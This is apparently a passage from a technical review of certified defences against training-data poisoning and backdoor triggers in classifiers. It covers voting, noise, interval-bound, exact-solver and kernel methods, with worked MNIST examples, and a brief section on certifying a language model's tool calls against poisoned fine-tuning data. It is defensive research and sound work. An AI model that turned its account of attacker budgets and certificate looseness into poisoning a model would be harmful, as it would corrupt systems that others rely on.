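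Against arbitrary changes, the shared features have to come from another source. Jia and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which substantially raised bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certificate does not cover poisoning of ImageNet, so they had to assume that nobody had poisoned the network.

Ghitu and Wicker rely on a pretrained model in the same way when they extend voting to text generation, where changing one word can alter every word after it. They split a dataset of 50,000 tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to insert or remove at least 249 examples (0.5%) to make the vote choose a different valid call. Running all 500 models took 150 seconds per response on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the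 original model.

Dropping the assumption that one poisoned example can flip a network's vote can also strengthen the guarantee. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand before its vote switches. If every network can withstand at least four, an attacker who has to flip nine votes must change at least 45 labels instead of nine.

With this count, a few large parts can be better than many small ones. On MNIST, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 356 changed labels with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200, among the test images that the vote got right. On CIFAR-10, they certified 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. The higher CIFAR-10 figure is still below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached in 2020 with different base learners, so it is mainly evidence of how loose the simple count can be. The main calculation is exact only for infinitely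 wide networks, and it covers changed labels but not changed images.

### Small changes to many images

All of these methods count an image as changed, however small the change. An attacker who brightens one pixel by one grey level in each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has made 2,000 changes by Levine and Feizi's count. Changes this faint are unlikely to do much harm, but 2,000 is far more than the 25 that even a unanimous vote of 50 networks can tolerate.

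A voting certificate is no stronger when the size of each change is limited, because its proof already allows for any change to a poisoned image. Rose and Oprea's method can give a stronger guarantee under such a limit, because it also adds random noise to the subsets on which the networks train.

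## How much does it help to know how far each image can be changed?

A voting defence can give a stronger guarantee against small changes by adding random noise to the training images. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, a noisy poisoned image looks almost the same as a noisy clean one, so the attacker can shift the votes only slightly.

Researchers first used randomised smoothing against changed test images, but it also works on training data. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes a version for changed labels. The developer trains many classifiers, each on a copy of the training set with some labels flipped at random, and lets them vote. The larger the margin of the vote, the more labels an attacker would have to change to change the result. Adding other kinds of random noise to the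 training data protects against other kinds of poisoning.

### Noise on every training image

RAB, the backdoor defence of Weber and colleagues, trains each network on the whole training set after adding a random number to every pixel of every image. The numbers come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, which sets the strength of the noise. The networks then vote on the test image, which also receives noise. If a share p₁ of the votes goes to the leading label and a share p₂ to the runner-up, the prediction is safe as long as

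total ℓ2 change < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The total covers all the training images and the test image. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the limit is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

RAB's weakness is that the change it allows per image shrinks as the attacker changes more images. This limit on the total change is fixed, and the total is δ√m when m images each change by δ. Under a limit of 1.16, one image may change by 1.16, a hundred images by 0.116 each, and ten thousand by 0.0116 each. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, 0.116 is about one grey level per pixel, and 0.0116 is about a tenth of a level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

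Stronger noise raises the limit, but not by enough. Suppose 300 images each move by 1, for a total of 17.3. Certifying against that change with the same 99% to 1% vote would require a σ of about 7.4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise would be more than seven times the difference between black and white. Rose and Oprea conclude that noise on this scale would destroy the networks' accuracy, and inaccurate networks would not produce a vote clear enough to certify.

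### Noise on small samples

The total grows so quickly because every network in RAB trains on every poisoned image. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) avoids this by combining noise with bagging. Each network trains on a small random sample, and the noise only has to hide the few poisoned images in that sample. If 300 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains 0.5 poisoned images on average, rather than all 300.

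BagFlip's noise replaces some pixel values with other values at random, and it can do the same to labels and to the test image. This noise is suited to defending against an attacker who can change only a few values in each image, but by any amount, which is an ℓ0 limit. For example, suppose all pixels are black or white and the noise flips each one with probability 0.2. A black pixel stays black in 80% of the noisy copies. If the attacker turns it white, it is black in only 20% of them. Changing that pixel can therefore shift the vote by at most 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times as much as it could without noise.

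An ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of features the attacker can change in each example, is realistic for some attacks. In a malware detection example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker adds one line of code to a set of harmless programs as a backdoor trigger. This changes very little in each program.

Knowing how far each image can be changed helps less for photographs, because a faint change can alter every pixel. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip then certifies no more than plain bagging does.

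Proving BagFlip's guarantee is harder than proving RAB's. An attacker who may change ten of 1,000 examples has more than 10³⁰ possible poisoned training sets, too many to check individually. Zhang and colleagues instead group the possible noisy samples by how much more or less likely the poisoning makes them, then assume that the networks fail on the groups that help the attacker most. This works because their noise is simple enough to keep the number of groups manageable. A different kind of noise or a different limit on the attacker would normally need a new proof.

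### Four separate limits

Rose and Oprea's framework, published in October 2026, is meant to remove the need for these separate proofs. It keeps the four limits of their threat model separate: the number of changed training examples (m), the change to each image (δ), changes to labels, and the change to the test image. Earlier methods made good use of only some of these. Plain bagging uses the number of changed examples but not the size of each change, while RAB limits the total change and trains on all the data.

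The developer trains each network on its own random sample of the training set, after adding noise to the sampled images and, if needed, to their labels. The networks then vote on the test image, which also gets noise if the attacker may change it. For each test image, the certifier takes the limits on the size of the changes as inputs and searches for the largest m at which the prediction is still safe. The poisoned fraction is therefore an output, as in the other voting defences, but the developer has to supply δ.

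### Measuring the attacker's influence

The framework is based on f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. The two distributions describe what a network may receive (a noisy sample and a noisy test image) before and after poisoning. To compute an f-divergence, one divides each outcome's probability after poisoning by its probability before, applies a function f to this ratio, and averages the results over the clean distribution. The function must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) must be 0. If the poisoning changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0.

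Total variation is the simplest member of the family, with f(u) equal to half the distance between u and 1. It is the largest amount by which the poisoning can change the probability of any event. If an attacker replaces a fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time, the total variation between the two coins is 0.2.

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) had already used f-divergences to certify smoothed classifiers without examining their internals. F-divergences also suit training data, partly because no processing can increase them. Training a network and reading off its prediction is processing, so a bound on the f-divergence for the noisy data also holds for the vote, whatever the network.

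The other concerns random samples. There are 60,000¹⁰⁰ ways to draw 100 images from MNIST with repeats allowed, far too many to examine. But the divergence over all samples is at most the average of the individual samples' divergences, and with Gaussian noise the worst case for each sample depends only on how many poisoned images it contains. Rose and Oprea therefore need to consider only 101 cases, one for each possible number of poisoned images from 0 to 100.

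### A worked example

Take the 60,000 MNIST training images, samples of 100, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and 300 poisoned images (0.5%). These are the sample size and noise level that Rose and Oprea use in their main MNIST experiments. If a sample contains j poisoned images and each has moved by at most δ in ℓ2, the whole sample has moved by at most δ√j. The total variation for that sample is then at most

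2Φ(δ√j / 2σ) − 1

| Poisoned images in the sample | Probability | Total variation if δ = 1 | Total variation if δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 0.683 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | about 0.92 | about 1 |
| Average over all samples | | 0.285 | 0.380 |

Without a limit on the size of the changes, every sample that contains a poisoned image counts in full, and the bound is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.394, the same as for plain bagging.

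As in plain bagging, a prediction is safe if its lead is more than twice the bound. This means a lead of more than 79 percentage points without a limit, 76 points if δ = 2 and 57 points if δ = 1.

The limit δ on how far each image can be changed helps less as δ grows relative to σ, the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a single poisoned image counts for 68% of what it would without the limit. With δ = 2 it counts for 95%, because the change is large enough to stand out from the noise. Doubling σ would bring this back down to 68%, but σ = 0.5 is already half the distance from black to white.

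### Tighter divergences

Total variation is easy to calculate by hand, but it overstates what an attacker can do to a lopsided vote. Suppose 1% of the networks vote for the runner-up and 99% for the leading label. With δ = 1, the attacker could raise the runner-up's share by up to 28.5 points, to 29.5%, according to total variation. But Gaussian noise makes it hard to turn such a rare event into a common one, and a more careful calculation shows that the share can rise only to about 23%.

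Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far the probability of an event after poisoning can exceed c times its probability before, for a given number c. With c = 1, this is total variation. Using all values of c gives the strongest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone, provided the divergences are exact.

The next table applies both calculations to a vote of 99% to 1%, again with samples of 100 and σ = 0.5.

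| Limit on each image (ℓ2) | Poisoned images tolerated, total variation | Poisoned images tolerated, hockey-stick |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | about 1,350 | about 3,300 |
| δ = 1 | about 610 | about 890 |
| δ = 2 | about 420 | about 420 |
| none | about 400 | about 400 |

The tighter calculation makes a large difference when δ is small and none when there is no limit on how far each image can be changed. This fits Rose and Oprea's proof that, for bagging without noise, the other divergences add nothing beyond total variation. The example with 300 images therefore understates the benefit of a small δ.

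Some slack remains even with hockey-stick divergences, because averaging over samples amounts to assuming that the worst-case network can identify which training images were sampled. A network can often do this from the images themselves, but noise may prevent it, so the true guarantee could be stronger. BagFlip's certificate, which the new framework reproduces exactly, has the same slack.

### Results on MNIST

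Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST fit this pattern. The certified number of poisoned images is substantially larger with δ = 1 than without a limit, but this advantage almost disappears with δ = 2.

Both changes are small. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, δ = 1 shifts each pixel by about 9 grey levels and δ = 2 by about 18. An attacker could also use δ = 2 to turn four black pixels white. So at this noise level, knowing the limit helps only against attacks that are barely visible. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.13 in the barrier method's main MNIST result allows an ℓ2 change of up to 3.64, and a poisoned image changed by that much counts for more than 99.9% as much as one that can be changed without limit.

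Noise also lowers accuracy. The tables don't show this because they assume the same vote in every row. Plain bagging was always more accurate when there was no attack. For a given test image, its networks will usually have a larger lead in the vote than networks trained on noisy images, so part of the gain from knowing δ only offsets the effect of the noise. When δ is large, the noise needed to hide the changes makes the digits unreadable, and in that case Rose and Oprea recommend using no noise.

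They also tested two other kinds of noise. Uniform noise draws every number within a fixed range with equal probability, and Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian bell curve. Both were competitive with Gaussian noise only when the limit was on the sum of the pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm). Even then, uniform noise was competitive only while less than about 1.2% of the images were poisoned, and Laplace noise was marginally better than Gaussian noise from about 1.5%. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, Gaussian noise was the best of the three.

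Training on small samples also takes much less computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks on MNIST, each with 200 passes over only 100 images. For their comparison with RAB, they trained each network with 20 passes over all 60,000 images, which is 60 times as much work per network.

### Backdoor triggers

The comparison with RAB concerns backdoors. A successful certificate guarantees that an image with the trigger gets the same label that a cleanly trained model would give the image without it. Plain voting does not guarantee this.

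Subsampling does not help against a changed test image, because every network must classify it. In the formula for one sample, the squared change δ²j becomes δ²j + δ_t², where δ_t is the limit for the test image. In the worked example, with both limits set to 1, even a sample without poisoned images has a total variation of 0.683. The average rises from 0.285 to 0.753, so the simple rule would require a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible, and it can no longer certify anything. Doubling σ to 1 lowers the average to about 0.45, so a lead of 90 points is enough. This explains why Rose and Oprea use stronger noise (σ = 0.75 or 1) for backdoors on MNIST.

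The new framework's clearest advantage over RAB is on a two-class task, telling ones from sevens, with 13,007 training images. Each poisoned image and the test image can be changed by a distance of at most 1. RAB's certified accuracy is trivial when more than 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, while the new framework's is still above 45% when 2% are poisoned, or about 260 images.

RAB probably fails well below 0.5%. With 10,000 networks and σ = 1, even a unanimous vote certifies a total change of only about 3, which covers fewer than ten poisoned images, or less than 0.1% of the training set. At 0.5%, the attacker changes 65 images and the total change is about 8.

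A certified accuracy of 45% is also lower than the accuracy of always answering "1", which is right for slightly more than half of the test images. The certificates are still useful for the individual images they cover. But for a developer who cares about overall accuracy, the result mainly shows that sampling is much better than adding noise to all the data, and that 2% is too high for the defence to be worth using.

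### Changed labels

Noise is less effective for labels, because a label can't be changed by a small amount. In the experiments with changed labels, each sampled label keeps its true value with probability 0.9. With two classes, a changed label then counts for 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of what it would count for without noise. With ten classes, each wrong label has a probability of only 0.011, so a changed label counts for 0.89. The noise also makes a tenth of the networks' training labels wrong.

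The tradeoff was worthwhile only on the two-class tasks. For telling ones from sevens, adding strong noise to both images and labels raised the certified poisoned fraction to 3.5%. With ten classes, Rose and Oprea found no improvement over plain bagging, even though they limited the changes to the images. An attacker who can switch labels therefore removes most of the benefit of knowing δ.

BagFlip can also handle changed labels, but only by treating the label as one more pixel. There must then be as many possible labels as pixel values, and both must get the same noise. The newer framework lets the developer choose the noise for labels and pixels separately.

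### Removing the noise before training

If noise makes images hard to learn from, a developer can try to remove it. Diffusion models are well suited to this because they are trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) proposed using them against clean-label poisoning. The developer adds Gaussian noise to the training images, passes them through an existing diffusion model and trains the classifier on the denoised images.

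The guarantee still holds after the diffusion model removes the noise, because no processing can increase an f-divergence. If the noisy clean images and the noisy poisoned images are hard to tell apart, they stay hard to tell apart after denoising. The denoised images are easier to learn from, so the networks may agree more often, and a larger lead gives a larger certified radius.

This argument requires the developer to trust the diffusion model, as with any pretrained model, and the guarantee applies only to a vote among many networks, each trained on images with fresh noise. A developer who cleans the images once and trains a single network gets an empirical defence that may work well but has no certificate. The method defends only against clean-label attacks because it does not correct wrong labels.

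### Knowing which images to distrust

A defender might know other things besides the size of the changes. Chen and others (2020) generalised bagging to other ways of selecting the training samples and showed that certified accuracy rises as the defender knows more about the training set and the attack.

For example, suppose that 40,000 of the 60,000 images come from a trusted source and 20,000 from the internet, and that the 300 poisoned images must all be among the internet images. Ordinary bagging would draw a third of each sample from the internet. If the developer instead draws 90 images from the trusted source and only ten from the internet, the probability that a sample contains any poisoned image falls from 0.39 to 1 − (1 − 300/20,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14, and the lead needed for a certificate falls from 79 points to 28.

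This is a bigger improvement than knowing that δ = 1, and it needs no noise. It also holds no matter how much the attacker changes the images. But the networks learn less from the internet images, which matters if those images show things that the trusted ones do not.

### If the limit is wrong

A certificate for δ = 1 does not cover an attack that moves even one image by 1.1. But the votes do not depend on δ, so once the developer has chosen the sample size and noise and trained the networks, the same networks can provide certificates for many values of δ. In the example with a 99% to 1% vote, the prediction is safe against changes of at most 1 to each of about 890 images, and also against any changes to about 400 images. The second guarantee still holds if the assumed limit is wrong.

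The same method can allow for a few images that exceed the limit. Suppose 300 images move by at most 1 and the attacker replaces ten others completely. A sample of 100 contains at least one of those ten with probability 0.017, so the total variation rises by at most that much, from 0.285 to about 0.30. The necessary lead grows by only about three points, so a developer who is fairly sure of a limit, but not certain that it holds for every image, can allow for some violations.

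Justifying a limit is harder. The attacker chooses the size of the changes, and the finished training set does not show how far each image has moved from its original. Inspecting the images by eye does not establish a limit either. Two people's handwritten sevens differ by much more than an ℓ2 distance of 2, so an attacker could replace one seven with a different, carefully chosen seven and the result would look normal. A defender who has kept the originals could measure the changes exactly, but could also just train on the originals.

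A limit on how far each image can be changed is most credible when something other than the attacker enforces it. For example, a developer might keep a low-resolution copy of each original and reject any image that no longer matches it. This limits only changes visible in that copy, so an attacker could still alter fine detail. Unless the developer can rule out such changes, they should rely on the guarantee that covers any change to an image, which plain bagging usually provides at a higher accuracy.

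## What does knowledge of the model and its training procedure buy?

Voting defences assume nothing about how a network learns, so their proofs must allow for one poisoned image flipping a network's vote. Developers usually know the starting parameters, the order of the images and the formula for every update. Several certifiers use this knowledge to prove limits on what poisoning can do to a single ordinary network, without voting or added noise.

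### Following training with intervals

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method called Abstract Gradient Training. It runs ordinary training and also keeps a lower and an upper bound for every parameter. The two bounds are equal at the start, because the attacker cannot influence the starting parameters. For each batch, the certifier then takes two steps:

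1. It finds the lowest and highest gradient possible for each parameter. (The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as the parameter increases.) The range has to cover every permitted poisoning of this batch and every parameter value that earlier poisoning could have produced.
2. It subtracts the step size times the highest gradient from the parameter's lower bound, and the step size times the lowest gradient from its upper bound.

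By induction, the final parameters lie between the bounds for every permitted attack. To certify the prediction for a test image, the certifier runs the image through the network with an interval for each parameter, which gives each label a range of scores. The prediction is safe if the leading label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score. If the test image may vary too, the same calculation covers backdoor triggers of limited size.

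The attacker may change up to n examples in each batch, moving each image by at most δ and each label by a stated amount. A limit of n per batch covers every attack on at most n examples in total, and larger attacks if no batch contains more than n poisoned examples. For each parameter, the certifier assumes that the attacker poisons the n examples that move that parameter furthest. These examples usually differ between parameters, so no real attack could reach all the bounds at once.

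The method can also cover arbitrary insertions and removals, but only if the developer clips the gradients. Otherwise a single extreme image could move the parameters by any amount. If clipping keeps each example's gradient between −κ and κ, replacing n examples in a batch of b moves the average gradient by at most 2κn/b, so larger batches give tighter bounds. With κ = 1 and ten replaced examples, the limit is 0.2 for a batch of 100 and 0.002 for a batch of 10,000.

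### Why the bounds are loose

A model with one parameter shows how interval arithmetic overstates the attacker's influence. The model predicts wx, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². It trains on a single point with x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker may move x by up to 0.1. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, so each update is

w(new) = w − 0.5 × x(wx − 1)

The first update gives w = 0.5x, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55. For the second update, interval arithmetic proceeds one operation at a time:

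- wx lies between 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and 0.55 × 1.1 = 0.605.
- wx − 1 lies between −0.595 and −0.395.
- x(wx − 1) lies between −0.595 × 1.1 ≈ −0.655 and −0.395 × 0.9 ≈ −0.356.
- The new w lies between 0.45 + 0.178 = 0.628 and 0.55 + 0.327 = 0.877.

The upper end of the computed interval is impossible. It starts from w = 0.55, which requires x = 1.1, but uses a gradient calculated with w = 0.45 and with x equal to both 0.9 and 1.1. If x is the same throughout, w after two updates is x − x³/4, which ranges from 0.718 at x = 0.9 to 0.767 at x = 1.1. The computed interval is therefore five times too wide.

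The interval widens with more training. It runs from 0.25 to 1.64 after five updates and from −6.6 to 8.4 after ten, although the true range after ten updates is only 0.91 to 1.10. In real training, when w is too high, the gradient pulls it back down. Interval arithmetic loses this correction because it pairs the highest w with the gradient for the lowest w.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) analyses this growth for its own interval certifier. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so each update can only widen the bounds on a parameter. The paper also shows that the bounds can start to diverge once the interval contains the best parameter value, even in a simple setting where ordinary training would converge. It concludes that fewer updates and smaller steps give more precise bounds.

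Taheri and colleagues, who developed the barrier method, criticise certifiers of this kind because their bounds loosen as training goes on. The criticism is correct for plain interval arithmetic, and FullCert's analysis supports it.

Sosnin and colleagues tighten the bounds within each update with an extended version of CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs. These preserve some of the dependencies that plain intervals lose. CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, but plain intervals were sometimes better for shallow, wide ones, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both and keep the tighter bound. The parameters still become separate intervals after every update.

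### What interval methods have certified

FullCert lets the attacker move every value in every training example by up to δ, and every value in the test example too. Its guarantee therefore covers any poisoned fraction, and the user does not need to know that fraction. The barrier method's guarantee is also meant to cover any fraction, but FullCert's is worst-case.

The budgets are tiny. Lorenz and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 9,831 MNIST images to tell ones from sevens, and certified 60% of the test images with a budget of δ = 0.0001. Always answering "1" would be right for slightly more than half of the test set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is about a fortieth of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

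The barrier method's main MNIST budget, 0.13, is 1,300 times as large as the interval bound. The two figures come from different tasks and networks, and the larger covers only sampled attacks, so they don't contradict each other. But a gap this wide suggests that the interval bound is far below what the network can withstand.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested FullCert on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in a plane that form two interlocking half circles. Certified accuracy fell from 84% at δ = 0.0001 to 72% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.1, which is worse than guessing. At 0.1, the standard deviation across random starting parameters was 15 percentage points.

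Starting from a network already trained on 100 clean examples raised the certified accuracy. But the better the network was at the start, the less certified training improved it. A network already close to its best accuracy gained almost nothing from the untrusted data.

Sosnin and colleagues' MNIST experiment covers all ten digits but considers only attacks that change labels. They first compressed each image to 32 numbers, a step that assumes the images are clean. They then trained a network with three updates, each using all 60,000 images. This did not certify a higher accuracy than a vote among 3,000 networks at any attack size, but the developer had to train and store only one network.

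In their more practical experiments, they started with a network trained on trusted data and fine-tuned only its last layers. For example, they trained a small convolutional network to detect disease in retinal scans, leaving out the rarest disease in the dataset. They then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing disease and could be poisoned.

When the attacker could change each value by up to 0.02 in about 500 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. Beyond that point, the certificate can't show that fine-tuning helped. When the attacker could change labels instead, this happened at about 600 scans, a fifth of the untrusted scans in each batch. These budgets are far more useful than FullCert's, but the network had already been trained to resist changed images, and only its last part was exposed to the attacker.

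Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even without any poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change the test scan by 0.009.

Sosnin and colleagues also certified models that predict a number instead of a label. They trained one to predict household electricity use from about two million records in 205 updates. Another predicts steering angles from a car's camera, and they fine-tuned its last layers on data in which the angles might have been altered. The method works better on such tasks and on two-class problems than on problems with many classes, because the interval bounds on the usual loss function for many classes are particularly loose.

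Computing the bounds increased the time per update on MNIST only from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but it made updates on the retinal scans take almost ten times as long.

### Keeping the links within each update

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) replaces interval arithmetic with an exact calculation of each update. It expresses the whole update, from the network's prediction to the new parameters, as a list of equations in which x is the same unknown wherever it appears. A solver then finds the lowest and highest possible values of each new parameter, and only these two numbers carry over to the next update.

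In the one-parameter example, this keeps x the same within an update but allows it to change between updates. The table compares the resulting ranges for w, calculated for this report.

| Updates | True range | Interval arithmetic | Exact within each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.450 to 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.718 to 0.767 | 0.628 to 0.877 | 0.718 to 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.900 to 1.028 | 0.252 to 1.642 | 0.897 to 1.041 |
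| 10 | 0.909 to 1.105 | −6.580 to 8.399 | 0.909 to 1.106 |

The bounds no longer diverge, because a high w now comes with the gradient that lowers it. Some of the small excess that remains is useful, because these certifiers allow fresh poisoning at every update and so also cover attackers who adapt as the model learns. For example, an attacker who can alter the data during training could use x = 1.1 in the first update and x = 0.91 in the second, which would produce w = 0.777.

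Because the example has only one parameter, it understates how loose the method's bounds can be. With many parameters, bounding each one separately also loses the relationships between them, so the next update must allow for every parameter being at its worst value at once. The 2025 paper *Abstract Gradient Training* extends the earlier method to more detailed descriptions of the possible parameters, such as polyhedra, which can rule out two parameters both being high.

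In MIBP-Cert's experiments, the exact calculation made little difference for tiny budgets but a large difference for bigger ones. On Two-Moons with δ = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 81% of the test points, compared with 72% for FullCert and 69% for Sosnin and colleagues' method. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, the exact calculation raised certified accuracy at the same budget from 38% to 51%.

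The solver also accepts threat models that no single distance can express. In a health survey of 714 older adults, some people had not answered the questions about mental health. For 98.6% of test cases, Lorenz and colleagues proved that the prediction would be the same whatever the missing answers in the training data were. When they instead allowed respondents to have overstated their mental health by one level, the share was 91.5%. (The model's accuracy was only 56%, so a certified prediction was often wrong.)

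This precision takes a lot of computation. A network with m parameters needs 2m optimisation problems per update, which would be 2.4 million for the MNIST network in the barrier experiments. Each problem also contains yes-or-no choices, because every hidden unit is either on or off for every image in the batch. Lorenz and colleagues count about 2,200 such choices for a network with 20 hidden units, two classes and a batch of 100. In the worst case, each additional choice doubles the number of combinations to check.

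Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but this becomes harder as the budget grows, because fewer units are certain to stay on or off. With batches of 100, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of branches explored in the first two updates from 116 to 174,552. Increasing the model from 102 to 152 parameters also lengthened one pass over Two-Moons from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds, whereas interval methods take a few hundredths of a second.

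MIBP-Cert has no image results. Its Two-Moons training stopped after about five to ten passes over 100 points, with all the points in one batch, so the experiments also don't show how the bounds behave over thousands of updates.

### Solving all of training at once

A method that also keeps x the same between updates has to treat the whole of training as a single optimisation problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* described such a method in February 2026, with equations that cover the attacker's choices, every update and the final test.

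This makes the certifier complete as well as sound. Suppose that a prediction in the one-parameter example would change if w rose above 0.80. Interval arithmetic cannot certify the prediction, because its upper bound on w after two updates is 0.877. This refusal is sound but unnecessary. A complete certifier would certify the prediction, because no permitted x gives a w above 0.767.

The solver computes a lower and an upper bound on the damage that poisoning can do. Any poisoned dataset it finds is a real attack, so the damage from that dataset is a lower bound. Relaxed versions of the problem give the upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found the worst attack and proved that it is the worst. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

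All the experiments use a single linear layer and small datasets. One model learned from 80 flowers, in 16 updates, to distinguish two kinds of iris. Another learned from 320 diabetes patients, and a third from 100 points in two half circles. No experiment uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 or any other image dataset.

Even at this size, the solver often could not finish. With the half circles, it proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 17 trillion ways to choose ten. With a neural network, a layer of 100 hidden units would add six million on-or-off choices in a single pass over MNIST.

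The older methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every experiment on these tasks. The paper attributes this to the small datasets. Changing one example affects the model far more when there are 80 examples than when there are 60,000, and with so few examples, loose bounds become too wide to certify anything.

### Certificates for very wide networks

Gosch and colleagues avoid following the updates by assuming that the network is infinitely wide. In that limit, theory describes the outcome of training through the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed throughout training. Its entry Qᵢⱼ measures how much a parameter change that raises the network's output for example i also raises it for example j.

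With a suitable loss function, the trained network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. For two classes, its output for a test example t is

f(t) = y₁α₁Qₜ₁ + y₂α₂Qₜ₂ + … + yₘαₘQₜₘ

where m is the number of labelled training examples, each yᵢ is a label of +1 or −1, and each αᵢ is a weight that training chooses between 0 and a fixed maximum. The sign of f(t) is the predicted class. A known set of conditions identifies the final weights directly, so bounds cannot accumulate over updates.

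The certifier first works out how far poisoning could move each kernel value. It then uses a solver to find the most harmful kernel values and weights that still meet the conditions for a trained model. If f(t) keeps its sign even then, the prediction is safe. The certificate is still somewhat loose because the certifier lets each kernel value move separately within its range, although poisoning one example changes many of them together.

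This looseness disappears when the attacker can change only labels, because the kernel depends only on the inputs. According to *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, an existing kernel certificate for changed labels in graph networks is sound and complete for the idealised network, but not necessarily for a finite one.

This certificate is mainly used on graphs, where changing one node's features also affects its neighbours' predictions. The kernel of a graph network already includes this effect. The attacker controls a stated fraction of the nodes, and the developer knows that some nodes are clean.

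The method suits graphs because they often have few labelled nodes. The optimization problem has two binary variables for every labelled example and a range of kernel values for every pair of examples. For all of MNIST, this would mean 120,000 binary variables and 3.6 billion kernel values. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' infinite-width certificates scale to MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they only cover attacks that change labels.

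The infinite-width assumption makes the problem manageable, but it weakens the guarantee for real networks. The error term (ln h)/√h, where h is the width of the narrowest layer, is 0.46 for 100 units and 0.09 for 10,000, so making the network a hundred times wider reduces the error only fivefold. The formula also omits a constant factor, so a developer can't tell how large f(t) has to be before the guarantee applies to the actual network.

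A kernel certificate could be wrong for a network that is too narrow, whereas loose intervals may fail to certify a safe prediction but never certify an unsafe one. Real networks also learn new features during training, while an infinitely wide network keeps its initial features. This difference probably matters most on image tasks.

### Is it a good exchange?

| Method | What the attacker may change | Largest model | Training | MNIST or CIFAR-10 |
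|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and colleagues | up to n examples per batch, by at most δ or without limit | last layers of a driving network | 1 to 3 passes, batches of 6,000 or more | MNIST, changed labels only |
| Lorenz and colleagues, FullCert | every training and test example, by at most δ | three layers | up to 100 passes | 60% on ones and sevens at δ = 0.0001 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, MIBP-Cert | every training example, by at most δ or under a custom rule | 30 hidden units | about 5 to 10 passes on Two-Moons | none |
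| *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* | up to n examples, by at most δ or to any value in a fixed range | one linear layer | 4 passes on the iris data | none |
| Gosch and colleagues | a stated fraction of nodes, by at most δ | infinitely wide | until the weights are optimal | changed labels only, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues |

The guarantee is strong because it is worst-case, apart from the infinite-width assumption in the last row. The developer deploys a single network, and one set of parameter bounds can certify any number of test images.

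As with voting defences, a developer can start from data that may already be poisoned. Bounds calculated around the poisoned images include the model that clean images would have produced, as long as the attacker stayed within the stated limits. The barrier method, however, needs a clean training set.

Most developers already have white-box access, since they know how they train their own models. Requiring it is a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor, or for anyone who builds on a network whose training is secret. All the methods that follow training step by step also assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the data, so each certificate covers training with only one random seed. A developer can choose the seed in advance and keep to it, and the proofs already assume that the attacker knows it. Changing the seed afterwards requires a new certificate.

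The claim that the model is unmodified needs more qualification, because the certifiers accept an ordinary training procedure but produce useful bounds only for some procedures. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method often requires larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual, and arbitrary changes to the data also require clipping. Training a digit classifier with three updates on compressed MNIST images, for example, is not normal practice. In practice, the developer has to adapt the training to the certifier, much as a voting defence requires many small training sets.

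The stated limits on the attacker are a smaller concern. FullCert needs no limit on the number of poisoned images, and the other step-by-step methods can repeat the calculation for several values of n. But the size limit δ is as hard to justify here as for defences that add noise, and the certified budgets for changed images are much smaller.

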